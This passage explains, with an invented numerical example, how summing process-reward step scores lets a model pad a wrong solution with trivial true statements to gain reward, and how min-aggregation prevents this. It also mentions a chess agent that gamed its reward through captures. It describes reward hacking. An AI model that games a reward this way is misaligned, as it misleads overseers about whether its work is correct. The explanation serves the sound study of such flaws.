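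In an invented example, a wrong solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and a correct one has two steps that each score 0.9. Summing the scores gives the wrong solution 2.0 and the correct one 1.8. If the model adds five obvious but true statements to the wrong solution, each scoring 0.9, the sum rises to 6.5. Using the lowest score instead gives the wrong solution 0.2, however much the model adds, and the correct one 0.9. The model can no longer make up for a bad step by collecting points elsewhere, as the chess agent did with captures. It can still gain reward from a bad step that the scorer mistakes for a good one.
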